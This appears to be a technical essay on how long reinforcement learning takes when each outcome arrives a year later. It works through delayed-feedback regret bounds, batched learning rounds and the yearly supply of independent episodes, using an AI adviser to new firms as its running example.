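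*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes the two kinds of credit, but sets the mixture for each decision based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. In tests on the household and shopping tasks with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method had the highest average success rate of those compared. Both experiments used simulated tasks that a computer can restart at will. They are evidence that finer credit helps when attempts are easy to repeat, but they did not test whether it reduces the number of outcomes a developer needs when each takes a year to arrive.

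Other methods use a judge to evaluate individual steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) revises the estimated value of each step after the attempt is over. According to *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), it uses the language model as a critic to do this. If a developer chose real outcomes to avoid rewarding whatever looks good to raters, adding a judge of individual steps brings back some of that problem.

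It may be impossible to tell from the records whether an action helped. Zhang gives a proof of this that is easy to adapt to firms. Suppose half of all owners are able, but the adviser's records don't show which ones. Able owners always hire, the others always cut costs, and every firm survives. Perhaps able owners would have failed if they had cut costs, while the others would have survived either way. Hiring then raises the average survival rate by 50 percentage points. But perhaps the less able owners would have failed if they had hired, while able owners would have survived either way. Hiring then lowers the rate by 50 points. The records are identical in both cases, so no method of dividing credit can determine from them whether hiring helps or hurts.

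In a simulator, the developer can return to the decision, try the other action and compare the results. With real firms, the nearest equivalent is to choose some recommendations at random, so that an owner's ability no longer determines which advice the firm follows.

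## What the wait costs: outstanding results and rounds of revision

Even a well-chosen random recommendation takes a year to produce a score. New firms arrive in the meantime, and the adviser has to help them before the results of its earlier advice are in. The wait hurts both these firms, which receive advice based on old results, and the developer, who loses years. Theorists have mostly measured the harm to the firms, as extra regret.

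### Results that arrive late

Suppose 20 firms start each week and each score arrives 52 weeks later. At any time, about 20 × 52 = 1,040 scores are outstanding. The usual unit of delay in the theorems is the episode, so the delay here is 1,040 episodes. If 200 firms started each week, the delay would be 10,400 episodes, although each firm would still wait a year.

For problems with one decision per episode, *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) adapts algorithms designed for immediate results. The method keeps a queue of unused results for each action. When the algorithm chooses an action, it receives the next result in that action's queue. If the queue is empty, the method repeats the action in the real world until a result for it arrives. The algorithm then works as it would without delay, because results for the same action are interchangeable,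 so the next score for hiring can come from any firm that hired.

The extra loss comes only from the repeated actions. If action i is worse than the best one by Δ_i, and at most G_i of its results are ever outstanding at once, then on average

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Δ₁G₁ + Δ₂G₂ + …

If two kinds of advice differ by 0.1 and 1,040 scores are outstanding, the delay adds at most 104 to the total regret. This limit is the same after 10,000 firms or a million, so the added regret per firm shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows.

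The proof assumes that the length of the wait does not depend on the result. This can easily be false for firms, because one that closes in March has a known result in March, while a survivor's result takes the full year. At the end of March, every available score for advice introduced in January would be a failure. The developer can avoid this bias by holding back each score until the firm's full year is over.

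### Many decisions and one delay

The queues do not work when the whole record of an episode arrives late, because the learner cannot sort results by state and action until the record arrives. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2023) studies two other rules for this case. *Active updating* revises the policy whenever new results arrive. *Lazy updating* waits until the number of observed visits to some combination of state, action and step has grown by a fraction 1/α. With α = 1, it waits until one of these counts has doubled.

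For lazy updating with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, they prove a bound of about

(1 + 1/α) × (regret without delay) + H²SA × E[τ] / log(1 + 1/α),

where E[τ] is the average delay in episodes. The bound without delay has to come from an optimistic algorithm of the kind described earlier.

The delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it because lazy updating leads to few policy revisions. There are HSA counts, and each can double only about log K times in K episodes, so the learner revises its policy at most about HSA log K times. At each revision, about E[τ] results are outstanding from firms that followed the old policy, and each of those firms can lose at most H. Multiplying these numbers shows that the delay adds at most about H × HSA × E[τ] × log K to the regret.

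Active updating may revise the policy every week, so it needs a different argument. Once the learner has seen more results for a combination than are still outstanding, it has seen at least half of the total. Its optimism bonus, which shrinks as 1/√N, is then at most √2 times what it would be without delay. Before that point the delay can do more harm, but only for a limited number of visits.

Howson and colleagues tested both rules in simulation on a chain of up to 30 states, where the learner had to keep moving right to reach the only reward. Average delays ranged from 0 to 500 episodes. The delay added regret in proportion to its length, as the theory predicts. Active updating did best, although lazy updating came close when it revised often.

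The delay term can be very large even though it is additive. On the normalised scale, it is about HSA × E[τ], or 600 × 1,040 = 624,000 in the firm example. No firm can lose more than 1 point, so the guarantee is uninformative until the adviser has served more than 624,000 firms. The delay term falls to an average of 0.1 per firm only after 6.24 million firms, which would take 6,000 years at 20 firms a week. Doubling the number of firms that start each week doesn't shorten this time, because it also doubles the number of outstanding results.

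Howson and colleagues prove that, for one algorithm, the delay term falls by a factor of H if the developer sees each firm's states promptly and only the rewards are late. In this example, it falls to about 52,000. Their proof assumes a late reward for each step, but the adviser gets a single late score for the year.

### When conditions can change during the wait

These bounds assume that the results of a given policy follow the same distribution throughout. Theorists also study *adversarial* problems, in which an opponent may choose a different set of rewards for every episode. Regret then measures how much worse the learner does than the best fixed policy in hindsight. A guarantee for this case holds for any pattern of booms and recessions that affects the rewards.

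The queue method no longer works, because last year's score for hiring may be a poor guide to hiring this year. Joulani and colleagues instead run a separate copy of the algorithm for each outstanding result. Each copy advises one firm and waits for that firm's score before advising another. A copy never acts while its own result is outstanding, so the guarantee for learning without delay applies to it, but it learns nothing from the other copies. With 1,040 outstanding scores, the method needs 1,041 copies, each of which advises about one firm a year.

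If regret without delay grows as √K, where K is the number of firms, this method multiplies it by √1,041, or about 32. The average loss per firm falls only as 1/√K, so matching the average loss without delay takes 1,041 times as many firms.

Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, prove a similar result for episodes with many decisions. Their learner sees each firm's path through the states immediately but receives the costs of its steps late. The delays may also depend on the costs, which allows for failures that become known early. Let D be the sum of all the delays over K episodes. Leaving out the effects of H, S and A, the regret grows as

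√(K + D).

The best earlier bound was (K + D)^(2/3). If every delay is 1,040 episodes, D is 1,040K, so the regret is about √(1,041K), which is again about 32 times √K.

The average loss falls to 0.1 when K reaches 1,041/0.1², or about 104,000 firms. At 20 firms a week, that takes 100 years. It would still take about 100 years at 200 firms a week, because the delay, measured in episodes, would also grow tenfold.

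A lower bound that Joulani and colleagues describe helps explain why extra firms don't help. The opponent holds the rewards fixed for one whole delay period and then changes them. The results of all the firms that start in one year therefore reflect only that year's conditions, and averaging over 1/ε² = 100 sets of conditions takes 100 years. This lower bound applies to a learner that sees what every action would have earned. Jin and colleagues report that the delay term in their own setting matches a known lower bound up to a factor of (HSA)^(1/4), about 5 in the firm example.

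Advice that helped firms last year will often help them this year, since the economy does not change adversarially. But the more the value of advice depends on the year, the less the developer gains by advising more firms at once.

### Why regret is a poor guide to the years

The 6,000-year figure includes the losses of every firm that received advice while the adviser was waiting. A developer who only wants a good final policy has less reason to count those losses. The developer needs to know how many times the adviser must wait for results before it can make its next useful revision.

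Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *A Reduction-based Framework for Sequential Decision Making with Delayed Feedback*, connect the two measures. They start from any algorithm that works in batches and plans each batch before it begins. When results are late, the learner simply continues the current batch until enough of them have arrived. The extra regret is then about

(largest loss per episode) × (number of batches) × (average delay).

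For a finite number of states, Yang and colleagues use an algorithm with about 2H + log log K batches, or roughly 28 in the firm example. On the normalised scale, the delay term is about 28 × 1,040 = 29,000, compared with 624,000 for lazy updating. They do not know whether the delay term could be smaller still.

They also cover results that never arrive, which would make the average delay infinite. If 90% of firms report within 60 weeks and the others never do, the main regret term rises by about 11%, and the delay term uses 60 weeks instead of the average. This assumes the firms that never report are like the others, which is doubtful if firms in trouble are the ones that stop reporting.

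At 20 firms a week, a delay term of 29,000 takes about 280 years to fall to an average of 0.1 per firm. Waiting takes up only 28 of those years, one for each of 28 batches. The remaining years spread the losses from those waits over later firms.

### From episodes to years

Suppose the developer works in M rounds. In each round, the adviser starts a batch of firms, waits for their scores and revises its policy. If all the firms in a batch start together, then

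calendar time ≈ M × (w + u),

where w is the wait for a score and u is the time needed to revise the policy. The batch may contain ten firms or ten million.

Usually the developer cannot start them all at once. If m firms can start each year, a batch of n takes n/m years to start. The length of a round becomes n/m + w + u, and for N = Mn firms in total,

calendar time ≈ N/m + M × (w + u).

Starting more firms each year reduces only N/m. The number of episodes the world can supply in parallel limits how far the developer can reduce it.

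Changing the policy every week does not avoid the second term. A policy introduced this week can use scores from firms that started a year ago, and its own scores will arrive a year from now. In ten years, at most about ten successive revisions can each use the results of the one before.

Revision itself can be slow. Gazi and colleagues describe practical reinforcement learning as a cycle of deployment, analysis and redeployment, with people overseeing the analysis. They note that digital health technology can change within a few years, so a developer who needs many rounds of revision risks basing later policies on outdated data.

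### Few rounds are enough for one decision

If each episode involves a single decision, a developer can find a good option in one round by testing all the options at once. More rounds let the developer drop bad options early, so fewer people receive them.

*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies this for two treatments, with clinical trials in mind. Its method splits each batch of patients equally between the treatments until a statistical test shows that one is better, then gives that treatment to everyone afterward. If the test is still inconclusive before the last batch, that whole batch receives the treatment with the higher average outcome so far.

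With n patients and M batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

n^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

For 10,000 patients, leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives these values.

| Batches | Growth of regret | Value for 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | 10,000 |
| 2 | n^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | n^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | n^(8/15) | 136 |
| 5 | n^(16/31) | 116 |
| A new choice after every patient | √n | 100 |

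Most of the benefit comes from the second and third batches, but the batches must differ greatly in size. With three batches, the first ends after about 193 patients, the second after about 2,700 and the third after 10,000. If a test on t patients fails to separate the treatments, the difference between them is probably no more than about 1/√t, so the next batch can be larger without risking a greater total loss. The possible loss in each later batch is about 193, since 2,700/√193 and 10,000/√2,700 are both close to 193.

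*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of options. About log log n batches are necessary and sufficient for the best worst-case growth rate. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 4 batches for 10,000 patients and about 5 for a trillion. Choosing the size of each batch after seeing earlier results works essentially no better than following a fixed schedule.

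When some options are clearly worse than others, a learner that can change its choice after each patient can achieve much lower regret, and matching it takes more batches. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that, for n patients, a number of batches proportional to log n is enough to come within a constant factor of that learner's regret. For 10,000 patients, the natural logarithm is about 9. If each batch is followed by a year's wait, the developer may prefer to use fewer batches and finish sooner, with higher regret.

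### A state must be reachable before it can be studied

When a task involves many decisions, the learner may need results from one round to collect the right data in the next. On the 12-step combination lock with five actions per step, hardly any attempts reach the later steps until the learner knows how to pass the first few, even if it can see where each attempt fails.

A large batch can cover several steps at once. For example, with 125 attempts the learner can try all 5³ sequences for the next three steps. One sequence passes all three steps, and the next round starts from there.

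| Rounds | Attempts in each round | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 million | 244 million |
| 2 | 15,625 | 31,250 |
| 3 | 625 | 1,875 |
| 4 | 125 | 500 |
| 5 | 125 in two rounds, 25 in three | 325 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 |

If each attempt takes a year, the learner can open the lock after 12 years with 60 attempts or after 3 years with 1,875. To finish in one year, it has to try every combination at once.

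The same trade-off appears in the theorems of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*. They require the learner to fix the number and size of its batches in advance. If its regret is to grow no faster than √K, apart from factors of S, A and H, it needs at least about

H/log_A(K) + log log K

batches. The log log K term is the same as for one decision. The other term is the number of rounds needed to work through H steps when a batch of K episodes can search about log_A(K) steps at a time.

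Their algorithm uses about H + log log K batches. After each batch, it estimates a range of possible values for every policy and discards any policy whose best case is below another's worst case. For the next batch, it chooses a mixture of the remaining policies that visits every situation any of them would visit often. One batch can then improve the estimates for all the remaining policies, so the learner does not need a separate round for each.

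The theorem guarantees the standard √(SAH³K) rate only when the number of episodes is enormous, because the regret bound has further terms with large powers of S, A and H. In the firm example, these terms fall to an average of 0.1 per firm only after about 10²¹ firms. The result establishes how the number of rounds grows, but the adviser could not use it as a plan.

In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask how many times a developer must deploy a new policy to find one within ε of the best. They allow large batches, but not exponentially large ones, and model the process as linear in d features. The worst case again requires about H deployments, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their example of a treatment with several stages, patients may drop out if an early stage does not work, leaving too few for the researchers to learn how to carry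 out the next stage.

The number of deployments also depends on whether all participants in a batch follow the same policy. If they do and the policy is not random, the lower bound rises to about dH. With 10 features and 12 decisions, that is about 120 rounds instead of 12. This is a reason for the developer to give different firms different policies within the same round.

These results show that long horizons make learning harder in a way that the horizon-free bounds do not measure. Those bounds limit the number of episodes but not how often the learner can revise its policy. Huang and colleagues point out that the difficulty Jiang and Agarwal suspected appears when one counts deployments.

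This difficulty remains even when a process works the same way at every step, because some states may still be out of reach early in an episode. In the game Breakout, for instance, a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. But when the process is the same at every step, the lower bound grows only with the smaller of d and H, so switching from monthly to daily advice would not necessarily multiply the number of rounds by 30.

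### The adviser in one, five or twelve rounds

The table applies the calendar-time formula to the adviser, assuming a one-year wait and immediate revision. It uses the simplified totals from earlier, which are 5,000 firms for processes that stay the same each month and 60,000 for those that differ by month. It holds these totals fixed to show the effect of the number of rounds alone, although fewer rounds may require more firms.

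| Rounds | Every batch starts at once | 5,000 firms, 20 a week | 60,000 firms, 20 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 5.8 years | 58.7 years |
| 5 | 5 years | 9.8 years | 62.7 years |
| 12 | 12 years | 16.8 years | 69.7 years |

The number of rounds determines almost all of a programme's length when firms are plentiful. When firms are scarce, finding enough of them takes most of the time, and seven extra rounds make little difference to a programme that already takes 60 years. A six-month wait for accounts in every round would add six years to the twelve-round programme but only six months to the one-round programme.

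Twelve rounds suit the case where good advice each month makes a new situation reachable, which the developer has to study before moving on to the next month. With five rounds, each has to cover two or three months. The adviser may need fewer than twelve, since with 5,000 firms the term H/log_A(K) is only about 2.3. The formula omits constants, so this number, like the others, is not a forecast.

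Some rounds can also be shorter than a year. If the developer sees each firm's state every month, the fifth round of a lock-like problem can end after five months, as soon as the firms have tried the fifth step. Twelve rounds would then take 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 months, or six and a half years. These shorter rounds are enough to learn how to reach a state, but learning how much the state is worth still requires the final score or an early signal that can stand in for it.

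### A good first policy

The lower bounds on the number of rounds assume that the learner does not initially know how to reach the important states. Huang and colleagues note that fewer rounds may be enough if the starting states cover the whole process or if every state is reachable within a few steps. A developer could come closer to the first case by recruiting firms in different financial conditions instead of only new ones.

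A sensible first policy can have a similar effect. Suppose a firm reaches a thriving state only after six right decisions in a row. Choosing at random among five actions would succeed in about one firm in 15,625, so a batch of 5,000 firms would probably contain no examples. An experienced consultant who is right 70% of the time would get about 12% of firms there, or nearly 600 of the 5,000. The developer could add some random variation to the consultant's advice so that the records also cover other actions.

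If the first batch covers every situation a good policy would lead to, the developer can learn from it without another round of exploration, and Ren and Xie's bound for fixed records applies. With a coverage factor of 5, that bound gave 72,000 firms for a single yearly score, leaving out constants and logarithms. Collecting that much data takes one year if all the firms start together and about 70 years at 20 firms a week.

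A careful developer would still test the resulting policy on new firms before relying on it. By the earlier calculation, estimating its average score to within 0.1 takes about 185 firms and another year.

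## How many independent one-year outcomes the world supplies

The timetables for the adviser were based on 20 new firms joining each week, or about 1,040 a year. In 2023, nearly 10,000 firms with employees started in the United States each week, so the adviser would have needed only about one in 500. A system that advised national governments would have far fewer outcomes to learn from, since the world has only about 200 such governments.

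### What counts as one episode

The number of episodes depends on the level at which the system acts. If it chooses each patient's dose, every patient in a trial is an episode, but if it chooses which molecule to develop, the whole trial is part of a single episode, even if thousands of patients take the drug. Similarly, a system that advises head teachers gets one result per school, while one that sets a district's curriculum gets one per district.

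| Episode | Who chooses the actions | Number a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer loan or subscription, followed for a year | The lender or company | 100 million | Assumption |
| The first year of a US firm with employees | The owner | 509,000 | Official count for 2023 |
| A patient's year in a clinical trial | Doctors, under an approved protocol | 300,000 | Assumption |
| A year at a US public school | The school, its district and the state | 100,000 schools in 13,000 districts | Rounded |
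| A novel drug approved in the US | The manufacturer, over many years | 50 | Rounded |
| One country's change to a given policy | Its government | 10 | Assumption |

The three assumptions could be several times too high or too low, but the supply would still range from a handful of episodes a year to many millions.

Companies that lend money or sell subscriptions are in the best position to use a learning system. They already set credit limits, prices and reminders for each customer, and a year later their own accounts show who has repaid or cancelled. Novel drug approvals barely qualify as one-year outcomes, because they come after years of trials. A count of approvals also leaves out the drugs that failed, and a learner would need those results.

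### New firms in the United States

In 2023, 508,777 new firms started in the US, according to *Business Dynamics and Investment*, which the US agency for science and engineering statistics (NCSES) publishes using Census Bureau data. The annual count fell 30% between 2006 and 2010, from 541,317 to 379,145. A deep recession therefore gives a developer fewer episodes for learning how advice works in a recession.

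Other definitions give very different totals. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports that 1.3 million business establishments opened in 2023. An establishment is a single location, so a chain that opens ten shops adds ten to the total.

At the other extreme, most business applicants never employ anyone. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) reports 496,443 applications for that month and projects that 28,994 of them, about 6%, will lead to a firm with employees within four quarters. A full year at that rate would produce about 348,000 such firms, or 473,000 if applicants had eight quarters to hire someone. The Census Bureau (2026) projected a similar number for June, 29,741 within four quarters.

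An adviser could start with the applicants, about 6 million a year, but it would then learn mostly about businesses without employees, and some of the episodes would share an owner. *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) counts everyone who starts working at least 15 hours a week in their own business. In an average month of 2025, 0.36% of adults who did not already own a business did so. Fairlie estimates that the yearly rate is only six to eight times the monthly rate, because the same person can start and close a business several times in a year.

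Fairlie also reports that 77.9% of new establishments survived their first year in 2025, compared with 79.4% in 2019 and 75.2% in 2009. The historical rate is very similar. Because these rates are well above the 50% assumed in the earlier trial example, outcomes vary less, and a trial to detect an improvement of five percentage points would need about 1,970 firms instead of 3,120.

A one-year score misses many later failures. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, 49.2% of new establishments survive five years on average, so more than half of the closures in that period happen after the first year.

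Official records are also slow. When the Census Bureau published its figures for February and June 2026, it knew the actual number of new employers only up to the end of 2023. A developer who relied on such records instead of collecting results directly from firms could add two years or more to the one-year wait.

### The share a system could direct

A developer cannot assign new firms to an adviser unless each owner agrees. The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that 8.2% of businesses with fewer than five employees used AI between September 2024 and August 2025. Adoption has risen since, but letting AI choose between hiring and cutting costs, sometimes at random, requires much more trust than using it to write invoices. A tenth of new firms, or about 50,000 a year, is therefore a generous upper limit on how many would agree.

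Existing public programmes are much smaller than that. Eleven federal agencies give small businesses grants for research, and NCSES counts 1,835 firms that received second-phase awards in 2024. That is about 0.4% of the number of new firms in a year, although the recipients need not be new. The agencies choose who gets an award, so they could in principle assign some awards at random among equally promising applicants.

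Even owners who join may ignore the advice. If they follow only half of the recommendations, the difference in outcomes between two kinds of advice shrinks by about half, and detecting it takes four times as many firms. 5,000 such firms provide about as much evidence as 1,250 firms that follow every recommendation.

For the other kinds of episode, the share a system could direct depends on how many people have to agree. One large lender could hand over a tenth of its accounts on its own. In clinical trials, the investigators would have to write the system into the protocol and get it approved, so 1% is more realistic than 10%. A school needs the support of its staff and district, so without a government programme a system might direct at most 1% of schools. Governments might consult a system, but few would let it choose a national policy, and hardly any would accept a policy chosen at random.

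### Why 100,000 firms can be worth 100

Firms that start in the same year share the same economy, so their results are not independent. Let σ² be the variance of one firm's score and ρ the correlation between the scores of any two firms in that year. The average of m independent scores would have variance σ²/m. Correlation adds ρσ² to the variance of the sum for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of firms, so the variance of the average becomes

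(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent firms whose average would have the same variance:

n = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the outcomes of any two firms have a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 firms provide about as much information on the average level of success as 100 independent firms, because 100,000 / (1 + 99,999 × 0.01) is about 100.

| Firms in one year | Effective number, ρ = 0.01 | Effective number, ρ = 0.0009 |
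|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 527 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,099 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,110 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many firms take part.

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 implies large swings in the survival rate from year to year, because ρ is the share of the variance in survival that comes from differences between years. With a survival rate of 78%, a single firm's result has a variance of 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.17. One percent of that is 0.0017, so the survival rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points between years.

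Actual survival rates vary less from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024) covers nine US regions and establishments born from 1994 to 2022. The simple average across regions ranges from 75.5% for establishments born in 2008 to 80.8% for those born in 2020, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. That implies a correlation of about 0.0009, the value in the last column of the table. At that correlation, the half a million new firms in a year provide about as much information as 1,100 independent ones.

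An adviser that worked in only one region would learn less. In the South Atlantic states (Delaware to Florida), the standard deviation between years is 2.1 points, and the ceiling is about 400 firms. A score based on profits could have an even lower ceiling if profits follow the economy more closely than survival does.

### Comparing firms within one year

The ceiling applies when a developer wants to know how well a policy performs on average. It is easier to find out which of two policies is better. If the developer assigns them at random to firms in the same year, a recession lowers both averages by the same amount and does not affect the difference. With 100,000 firms divided equally and a standard deviation of 0.41 for each result, the standard error of the difference is

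2 × 0.41/√100,000 ≈ 0.0026,

or about a quarter of a percentage point.

Comparing this year's firms with last year's also picks up differences between the years that affect every firm. If these yearly effects are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. An apparent gain of 3 points could then easily be luck, even with unlimited firms. An adviser that revises its policy every year should therefore keep some firms on the old policy each time.

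Random assignment doesn't remove differences in how a policy works from year to year. Early expansion might raise the survival rate by 5 points in a boom and lower it by 5 in a recession. Let τ be the standard deviation of the policy's effect between years. If the developer compares two equal groups, with m firms in total each year for T years, the variance of the estimated average effect is about

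τ²/T + 4σ²/(mT).

Adding firms reduces only the second term. If τ is 5 points, the estimate from a single year has a standard error of at least 5 points, even with a million firms. Reducing it to 2 points takes more than six years.

The developer could try to learn separate policies for booms and recessions, but one recession can differ a good deal from another. Establishments started in 2001 and in 2008 both faced a recession. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, the Middle Atlantic states had one of the three lowest regional survival rates for establishments started in 2001, at 74.8%, and the highest for those started in 2008, at 78.0%.

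### Results go out of date

Differences that persist for years can also reverse. Among establishments born in 1996, 81.2% survived their first year in New England and 73.8% in the Pacific states. Among those born in 2021, 77.9% survived in New England and 84.6% in the Pacific states, so New England went from 7.4 points ahead to 6.7 points behind. The gap does not measure the effect of location, because businesses were not assigned to regions at random, but it does show that an old comparison can become misleading even when it draws on thousands of businesses.

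Change can be fast, too. The Pacific rate fell from 84.6% to 77.1% for establishments born just one year later.

Developers can give older results less weight, but this also reduces the effective sample size. For independent results with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

n = (w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …).

Suppose the adviser gets the same number of results each year and gives each year half the weight of the following one. The weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2, and their squares add up to 4/3, so n is 2² ÷ (4/3) = 3. The developer never has the equivalent of more than three years' results, however long the programme lasts. If the weights fall by only 10% for each year further back, the limit is 19 years' results, but more of them may be obsolete.

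Sometimes the participants change as well as the conditions. Gazi and colleagues describe HeartSteps, a phone-based system that encourages physical activity. Researchers first deployed it among sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then twice among people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and later among people with obesity in the Southwest. They also updated the system repeatedly. The early results therefore come from different people and a different version of the system than the later ones.

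### When advised firms compete

A randomised trial is misleading if advice to one firm changes the results of another. Suppose a town has 100 hairdressers and the adviser tells 50 of them, chosen at random, to advertise. Their survival rate rises by 5 percentage points, but only because they take customers from the other 50, whose rate falls by 5 points. The trial shows a benefit of 10 points, yet if all 100 advertised, none would gain. Running the same trial in more towns would reduce the random error but not this bias.

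The developer could avoid this by giving the same advice to every firm in a town and comparing towns, but that reduces the effective sample size. Suppose the country has 500 towns, each a separate market with 1,000 new firms, and results within a town have a correlation of 0.01. By the formula, each town counts as about 91 independent firms, so all 500,000 firms count as about 45,500. Even this figure assumes that the markets are separate, which is not true of firms that sell nationwide.

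The adviser can also make outcomes statistically dependent between firms that never compete. Gazi and colleagues note that pooling data across people to speed up learning creates this kind of dependence. For example, if the first ten firms that hire happen to fail, the adviser may steer hundreds of later firms away from hiring. Those firms' records then partly reflect the bad luck of the first ten.

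### Limits on experiments

Gazi and colleagues point out that the risk of harming or burdening people limits how freely a system can try actions. People may also stop using the system, for example by deleting a health app after too many unhelpful prompts. In clinical trials, investigators often have to specify the learning algorithm in advance and cannot change it midway without invalidating the results.

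The law limits some experiments more than others. A US lender that refuses credit must be able to tell the applicant why, so it can randomise the timing of reminders much more easily than refusals. Cost also limits experiments. If business owners accepted random recommendations only with a guarantee that cost the developer $10,000 per firm, a trial with 5,000 firms would cost $50 million.

Suppose the owners let the adviser choose 10% of its recommendations at random. With five possible actions, each action the adviser would not otherwise recommend comes up 2% of the time. About 100 of the 5,000 firms receive that action in a given month, or ten in each of the 10 business states if firms are evenly spread. If every recommendation were random, 100 firms in each state would receive it. Compared with fully random recommendations, randomizing only 10% raises the coverage factor in the bounds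 for fixed records from 5 to 50, so those bounds require ten times as many firms.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below multiply the yearly supply of episodes by the share that a system might direct, assumed to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. For new firms, the low estimate takes the supply from the annual rate implied by the February 2026 projection, the middle one from the official count for 2023, and the high one from a count of every new business location.

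| Episode | Yearly supply assumed | Low (0.1%) | Middle (1%) | High (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan or subscription | 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| New US firm | 348,000 / 509,000 / 1.3 million | 350 | 5,000 | 130,000 |
| Patient in a one-year trial | 300,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| US public school | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Novel drug | 50 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 5 |
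| National policy change | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The high estimate is most plausible for loans and subscriptions, where a few large companies could reach it by themselves. For new firms, it requires one owner in ten to accept the adviser and counts each branch of a chain as a separate episode. For schools, even the middle estimate requires persuading a thousand of them. If the system sets policy for whole districts, the three school estimates fall to about 13, 130 and 1,300.

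These are the numbers of episodes for comparing policies within a year. The useful numbers could be several times smaller, because participants may not follow the advice and may compete with one another. Including other countries would increase the supply, and firms in economies that rise and fall at different times would add more information than the same number of extra American firms.

The correlation of 0.0009 reduces the three estimates for new firms to the equivalent of about 270, 910 and 1,100 independent firms for judging the average level of success. The high estimate contains 26 times as many firms as the middle one but provides only about a fifth more information. A second year with a different economy would double the information.

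## Required episodes set against available episodes

If 1% of new firms agreed to use the adviser, about 5,000 would join each year, which matches the lower bound of SA/ε² episodes. Collecting that many episodes would take thousands of years if each one were a country's change of policy.

The table divides several of the episode requirements from earlier sections by the number of episodes available each year. It uses the middle estimates of supply for loans and firms, but the high estimate of one change a year for national policy, because the middle estimate there is only one every ten years.

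| Requirement at ε = 0.1 | Episodes | Loans or subscriptions, 1 million a year | New firms, 5,000 a year | National policy, 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 10 fixed policies | 12,000 | 4 days | 2.4 years | 12,000 years |
| Transitions the same every month: SA/ε² | 5,000 | 2 days | 1 year | 5,000 years |
| Transitions that differ by month: SAH/ε² | 60,000 | 3 weeks | 12 years | 60,000 years |
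| One total score, records of random advice: H²C/ε² | 72,000 | 4 weeks | 14 years | 72,000 years |
| One total score, learner explores: C_cov d H³/ε² | 432 million | 432 years | 86,000 years | 432 million years |
| All 12 stages must succeed, 2 actions at each | 4,096 | 1.5 days | 10 months | 4,096 years |
| All 12 stages must succeed, 5 actions at each | 244 million | 244 years | 49,000 years | 244 million years |

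These times cover only starting the episodes. The last episode still takes a year to finish, and each further round of revision adds another year. The first row includes constants and a 5% risk of error, which the other formulas leave out. Without them, choosing among 10 policies takes 10/ε² = 1,000 episodes, or about ten weeks' supply of new firms.

For loans, the wait for outcomes matters far more than the supply of accounts. A lender could start 60,000 accounts in three weeks, but a method with 12 rounds would still take 12 years. The exceptions are the two rows with hundreds of millions of episodes. The 432 million figure comes from Chen and colleagues' guarantee, and nobody has shown that a ten-state problem needs that many. The 244 million episodes are required, but only for a learner that cannot see which stage failed.

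For new firms, the answer depends mainly on whether lessons from one month apply in the next and how many owners agree to take part. Enrolling 60,000 firms would take 171 years at the low estimate of 350 a year and less than six months at the high estimate of 130,000 a year.

National policy provides so few episodes that the choice of formula hardly matters. Even if a system directed all ten of the assumed policy changes each year, it would have 200 results after 20 years. By the SA/ε² formula, that is enough only to choose between two actions in a single situation.

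The growth rate for transitions that differ by month is now known very precisely. The latest result, *Closing the Log Gap* (2026), presents an algorithm that matches the lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues up to a constant, without the extra logarithms of earlier guarantees. But the match holds only for very small ε. With the adviser's numbers, ε would have to be below about 0.00015 on the normalised scale, where the formula gives 26 billion firms. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether 60,000 is the right figure at ε = 0.1.

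### Higher accuracy and more varied firms

An ε of 0.1 is lenient if the score is survival. About 78% of new US establishments survive their first year. If the best possible advice would raise that to 85%, ordinary practice is within 0.1 of the best, and the developer could meet the target without training anything. A useful adviser would need an ε of 0.05 or less.

Ten states are also very few. Dividing the firms in each state among ten industries gives 100 states. The next table shows how many years' worth of new firms each requirement takes after these changes.

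| Requirement | ε = 0.1, 10 states | ε = 0.05, 10 states | ε = 0.1, 100 states | ε = 0.05, 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 10 fixed policies | 2.4 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| SA/ε² | 1 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| SAH/ε² | 12 | 48 | 120 | 480 |
| H²C/ε² | 14 | 58 | 14 or more | 58 or more |
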